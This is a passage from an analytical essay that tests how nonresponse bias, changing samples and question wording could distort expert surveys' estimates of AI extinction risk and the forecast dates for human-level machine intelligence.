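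The risk results are easier to overturn. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at least a 5% chance, so the odds among respondents were 57.8 to 42.2, or 1.37 to 1. These odds equal the odds in the whole field multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' response rates. If people who would give at least 5% were 1.37 times as likely to reply as people who would give less, only half the field would give at least 5%. With any larger ratio, the true median is below 5%.

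Each column in this table shows what the true share would be if people at or above that column's threshold were more likely to reply than everyone else.

| How much more readily they replied | Gave at least 5% | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No more readily | 58% | 38% |
| 1.2 times | 53% | 34% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% |

A response-rate ratio of 1.37 means a small difference in behaviour. If the 18,459 people with working addresses had been evenly split, about 17.4% of the more worried half and 12.7% of the less worried half would have replied, a difference of about 430 replies.

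The cluster of answers at 5% makes the median look more stable than it is. About 20% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5% but below 10%, and most of them probably typed exactly 5%. These answers run from about the 42nd percentile to the 62nd. The 45th percentile, AI Impacts' worst case for drop-out, is only about three percentiles above the bottom of that range. The true median would be 10% if people with answers below 10% were about 1.6 times as likely to reply as the rest.

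If the ratio were 1.5, the true median would not be far below 5%. People who would answer below 5% would make up 52% of the field, so the median would be near the top of their answers, perhaps 3% or 4%. The mean would also fall only slightly. If respondents who gave at least 5% averaged 15% and the rest averaged 1%, which fits the published mean of 9%, the true mean would be just under 8%.

Even less bias would change some of the other published medians. The 2023 question about humans failing to control advanced AI had a median of 10%, because 51% of respondents gave at least that much. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three extinction questions gave at least 10%. If people who would give at least 10% were only 1.04 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is half. Random sampling error is about 2.5 points either way, so even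 with no bias the sample could not show that a majority of the field gives at least 10%.

### How likely a ratio of 1.4 is

The 492 people who opened the survey and left could not realistically have changed the median on their own. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall only to 49%. The share would stay above half unless at least 457 of them (93%) would have given less than 5%, compared with 42% of those who answered. If 70% would have, the share would be 54%.

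The 15,189 people who never opened the survey could change the results far more. Among respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5%. The 5% median holds for everyone invited only if at least 48.6% of non-respondents would also give at least 5%, so the gap can be no larger than about 9 points. Some telephone polls with low response rates have missed by more than that.

The strongest evidence for the survey is the 5% median on the extinction questions among respondents who had barely thought about AI's social impacts. But the median doesn't show what share of that group answered at least 5%. If the share was 51%, a slight difference in response rates between people with higher and lower estimates would be enough to bring the median below 5%, while a share of 65% would make the result much safer.

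The largest gaps in response rates between demographic groups are roughly 1.5 times, close to the ratio of 1.4. Commenting on Grace's announcement, Paul Christiano used these gaps to estimate that a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. Even if the people counted in the 40% were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, which would put the true figure at about 20% (18% by the exact formula), he thought the error would be comparable to others in the survey.

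On its own, a gap in response rates between demographic groups produces a smaller gap between people with different opinions. Suppose that academics make up half the field and reply 1.5 times as readily as everyone else, and that 60% of academics and 50% of the others would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. People who give at least 5% would then reply only about 1.04 times as readily as those who give less. For this ratio to reach 1.4, opinion itself would have to affect whether people replied to a vaguely worded email.

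An effect that strong seems possible but not likely. However, Christiano, who defended the survey, guessed that worried researchers might be up to 1.5 times as likely to reply, and a ratio of 1.5 would be enough to bring the median below 5%. A modest bias could therefore overturn the claim that a typical researcher gives extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. It is much safer to claim that a large minority does, because even if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, 41% of the field would still give at least 5%.

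### Bounds without assumptions

Without any assumption about non-respondents, the survey results are compatible with a very wide range of opinion among the researchers invited. With a response rate of 15%, the 38% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance make up 0.15 × 38% = 6% of everyone invited. The true share is 6% if no non-respondent agreed with them, and 6% + 85% = 91% if every non-respondent did. The 2024 round had a response rate of 10%, so the true share behind its 51% could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

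The responses alone put no useful bounds on the HLMI date. If every non-respondent thought HLMI would never arrive, the aggregate forecast could not exceed 15% for any year. If they all thought it was already feasible, the aggregate would be at least 85% on the day of the survey. Both cases are absurd, but ruling them out requires an assumption about people who did not answer.

The range narrows considerably under the modest assumption that non-respondents differ from respondents by at most 10 points. The largest possible error is then 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points, so the true share giving at least 10% is between 30% and 47%, and the aggregate forecast for 2047 is between 42% and 59%. If the limit is 20 points, the ranges widen to between 21% and 55% for the share and between 33% and 67% for the forecast. If worried people are 1.5 times as likely to respond, the gap between respondents and non-respondents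 is about 11 points, so readers who accept Christiano's limit need a range slightly wider than the 10-point one.

### Compared with the wording of the question

The wording of the question changed the HLMI date more than nonresponse plausibly could. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% date in 2040, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, and using only the fixed-years wording would have made it ten years later.

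For nonresponse to hide an error of ten years, the aggregate forecast for 2047 would have to be about 15 points too high, assuming that the curve rises by 1.5 points a year. In the example where the halves gave 75% and 25%, this requires

25 × (r − 1) / (r + 1) = 15

where r is how many times as readily the early half replied. The answer is r = 4, which is far larger than any response gap between groups that the organisers measured in 2023. Even a twofold advantage would move the date by no more than about 6 years in that example, about a third of the 17-year gap between the two wordings.

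Nonresponse could affect the results on risk about as much as question wording does. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% across the three versions of the extinction question. If people who would give at least 10% were 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, the true shares would be 32% and 41%, about 10 points lower.

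## Whether a changed sample explains changes between years

Each round of the ESPAI surveyed a largely different set of authors, so the forecast dates could move even if no researcher changed their mind. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio reports those for 2024.

| Round | Answers on HLMI | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
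| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | | | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and another five years earlier by December 2024. The 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) first moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, although the 2016 figure was based on only 97 answers.

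### How new people can move a date

If new people replace a share s of the sample, and they expect HLMI d years sooner than the people they replaced, the average forecast moves earlier by about s × d years. For example, replacing a quarter of the sample with people who expect HLMI eight years sooner moves the average two years earlier.

The field grew so much that at least four fifths of the NeurIPS and ICML authors on the 2022 list had not been on the 2016 list, yet the 50% date moved by only one year. The newcomers may have held much the same views as their predecessors, or their different views may have offset a change of opinion among those who stayed. The published averages don't show which happened.

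A change in the regional mix would have had a modest effect on the forecast date. The share of respondents with a first degree from Asia rose from about 31% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Even at the 2016 gap of 44 years between the forecasts of respondents educated in Asia and in North America, that 8-point rise would bring the date forward by only about three and a half years. At the 2023 gap of 11 years, it would do so by less than one year.

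People who answer in more than one year can also affect the trend. Some may remember their last answer and repeat it, which would hide a change in the field's opinion. Others may have thought more about HLMI because the survey asked them about it.

Nonresponse bias distorts a trend only if the bias changes between rounds. If people who expect HLMI early were 1.5 times as likely as others to reply in every round, each round's forecast would be a few years too early, but the change between rounds would be about right. A falling response rate matters if it falls faster among people who expect HLMI early than among people who expect it late, or the reverse.

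### From two venues to six

The 2023 survey added four venues to NeurIPS and ICML. Of the people who opened the survey, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML. To check whether authors from the added venues had made the forecasts earlier, Grace and colleagues compared the dates by which forecasts reached a 50% probability for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), full automation of labour (FAOL), four occupations and the 32 tasks included in both rounds.

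| Milestone | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|
| HLMI | 0.25 years |
| FAOL | 6.3 years |
| Beating professional testers at all Atari games | 4.5 years |
| Telephone banking | 1.3 years |
| Each of the other 30 tasks | less than 0.6 years |
| Each of the four occupations | less than 0.5 years |

Grace and colleagues do not say which group gave the earlier dates. They describe the comparison in the main text as NeurIPS and ICML authors against the full sample, but in the appendix as the original venues against the new ones. Either way, leaving out everyone from the new venues would move the 2047 date for HLMI only slightly, by three months if the comparison was with the full sample or by about five weeks if it was with the new venues alone.

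Authors from the new venues made up only 42% of the sample, so they would have had to expect HLMI about 31 years sooner than the others to account for the whole 13-year drop. Grace and colleagues give no margin of error, but with about 1,700 forecasts, a true gap of around two years could probably go undetected by chance. That gap would explain about one year of the drop.

The six-year difference for FAOL could be due to chance. The FAOL curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year between its 10% and 50% dates, so six years corresponds to about 3 points. With 774 answers split between two groups, random variation could produce a gap of 5 points. Even if the difference is real, it is small compared with the 48-year drop between the two rounds.

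The task results also look like noise. The differences go one way for 19 tasks and the other way for 13, and average about a tenth of a year. The Atari result stands out, but only about 250 people answered each task question.

### Whether this settles the 13-year drop

The comparison of venues rules out the new venues as the main cause of the changes between years. But it covers only people who answered in October 2023, so it can't show whether they differed from the 2022 respondents for some other reason.

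Newcomers at NeurIPS and ICML, the venues surveyed in both rounds, are unlikely to explain the change in forecasts. If a third of the 2023 respondents from these venues had joined the field since the previous round, they would have had to expect HLMI 39 years sooner than the people they replaced to account for the change. The organisers' comparison of newer and more experienced researchers used a small sample, but it would very probably have shown a gap that large.

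Chance is also unlikely to explain the change. The organisers compared the two rounds with Yuen's test, which leaves out the most extreme answers before comparing averages. Among people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The test used only this form of the question, so a different balance between the two forms can't explain the drop. But it accounts only for sampling error, so it can't distinguish a change in views from a change in the kind of people who replied.

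A change in who chose to reply is harder to rule out, but it would have to be large to explain the shift. The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, so it was probably at about 37% in 2047, the year the 2023 curve reached 50%. Suppose that every researcher gave HLMI either a 75% or a 25% chance by 2047, and that nobody changed their mind between the surveys. The 75% group would then have grown from 24% of respondents in 2022 to 50% in 2023. For that to happen, its readiness to reply, relative to the 25% group's, would have had to roughly triple in a little over a year.

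ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation all came between the two surveys. These events may have changed researchers' opinions, but they may also have made sceptics more tired of the subject and less willing to answer an email about it. A threefold change seems too much to expect from this fatigue, especially as the invitation was vague.

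Changes to the questionnaire may also have contributed. AI Impacts kept nearly all the questions the same but changed their order and flow, and the forecasts are sensitive to how the questions are asked. Still, most of the 13-year drop is probably a real change of opinion among the kind of researcher who answers these surveys. Opinion among researchers who never answer may have changed by more or by less.

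### Asking the same people again

Surveying the same people twice removes the problem of a changing sample, because researchers can compare each person's new forecast with their old one. Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 respondents in 2019 and believed they were the first to do this for forecasts of AI progress. Only 24% replied, which left 49 people with two forecasts to compare.

Those 49 people now give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2076, which is 14 years later than their 2016 estimate. A shift of that size could be due to chance in so small a group.

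The team's fresh sample of NeurIPS and ICML authors gave a 50% date of 2060, only two years later than the whole 2016 sample analysed in the same way, while the repeat sample suggests that researchers had become more cautious. Both samples may still reflect the same shift, because they were given different definitions. The repeat sample had the 2016 definition, under which machines must beat human workers at every task. The fresh sample had an easier one, under which machines need only outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and would presumably have given a date later than 2060 on the 2016 definition.

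This method relies on people who answer twice, who are a more selected group than people who answer once. The 49 matched respondents were 3% of the 1,634 authors invited in 2016. If people who lose interest in the subject also stop expecting early HLMI, a repeat survey will miss those who changed their minds.

A repeat sample also misses people who joined the field after it was recruited. A group recruited from the 2015 conferences can't include anyone who entered the field in 2017, so after a few years it represents experienced researchers rather than the current field. Zhang and colleagues combined a repeat sample with a fresh one, which addresses this problem only if both groups get the same question.

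Random assignment of questions makes repeat samples smaller still. Suppose half of the 2,778 people who answered the ESPAI in 2023 were invited again in 2024, and 24% of them replied, as in 2019. There would be about 330 repeat respondents. About three in five respondents forecast HLMI in 2023. If the same share did so in 2024, about 125 people would have given a forecast in both years, and about 60 would have done so in the same form. The organisers could avoid most of this loss by giving returning respondents the questions they had before.

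### Drop-out in a monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its standing panel of experts, LEAP, every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Members who stop answering can distort the panel's trends in the same way as the people who ignored Zhang and colleagues' second survey. The institute does not appear to have published the panel's drop-out rate.

If 95% of the panel members who answered one month also answered the next, and nobody returned after leaving, only about 60% of the original panel would remain after ten months. The average forecast could then change simply because the members who left held different views from those who stayed.

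LEAP can check for this better than the ESPAI can, because it has earlier forecasts from everyone who has left. The institute could compare those forecasts with those the remaining members gave at the same time. It could also calculate each trend using only the members who answered every wave. If that trend matched the whole panel's, drop-out would be unlikely to explain the change.

### The 2024 round

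The 1,580 people in the 2024 sample had published at the same six venues as the 2023 respondents, so these two rounds are easier to compare than the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

The smaller sample makes the 2024 survey's forecast date for HLMI less precise but does not bias it earlier or later. If about three in five respondents forecast HLMI, as in 2023, the 2024 date is based on about 975 answers. The margin of error on the difference between the two rounds is then two to three years, so chance is unlikely to explain a five-year shift to an earlier date.

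The lower response rate is a more serious concern. Suppose that in 2023, 35% of the field (the early group) gave HLMI a 75% chance by 2042 and everyone else gave it 25%, for an average of 42.5%. To raise the average among respondents to 50% without any change of opinion, the early group would have to supply half of the replies. At an overall response rate of 10%, about 14% of the early group and 8% of the others would have replied. The comparable overall rate in 2023 was about 14%, so if both groups had replied equally often that year, the early group's rate would have stayed the same and the whole fall would have come from the others. That is possible but unlikely, because the December timing and fatigue with repeated invitations would have affected both groups. A smaller imbalance could easily account for a year or two of the five-year change.

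When companies publish less, fewer of their researchers appear on each new list. If this removed researchers who made up 5% of the sample and expected HLMI ten years sooner than the rest, the published date would move half a year later. If they expected it later than the rest, the published date would move earlier.

A change in the analysis could also create a false trend. Adamczewski found that the method of averaging has a large effect on the curves, and he wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds. But Portfolio gives the same 2047 date for 2023 as the journal paper, which suggests that the organisers kept the earlier method for the published comparison. For 2022 it gives 2059, one year earlier than the paper's date.

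A change in who replied could explain the trend in extinction risk much more easily than the trend in dates. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction question doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But 47% of those who answered that question in 2023 gave at least 10%, so a small shift was enough to move the median to the next round number. Across all three versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. That whole increase could have occurred without anyone becoming more worried if people who would give at least 10% were as likely as others to reply in 2023 and 1.2 times as likely in 2024.
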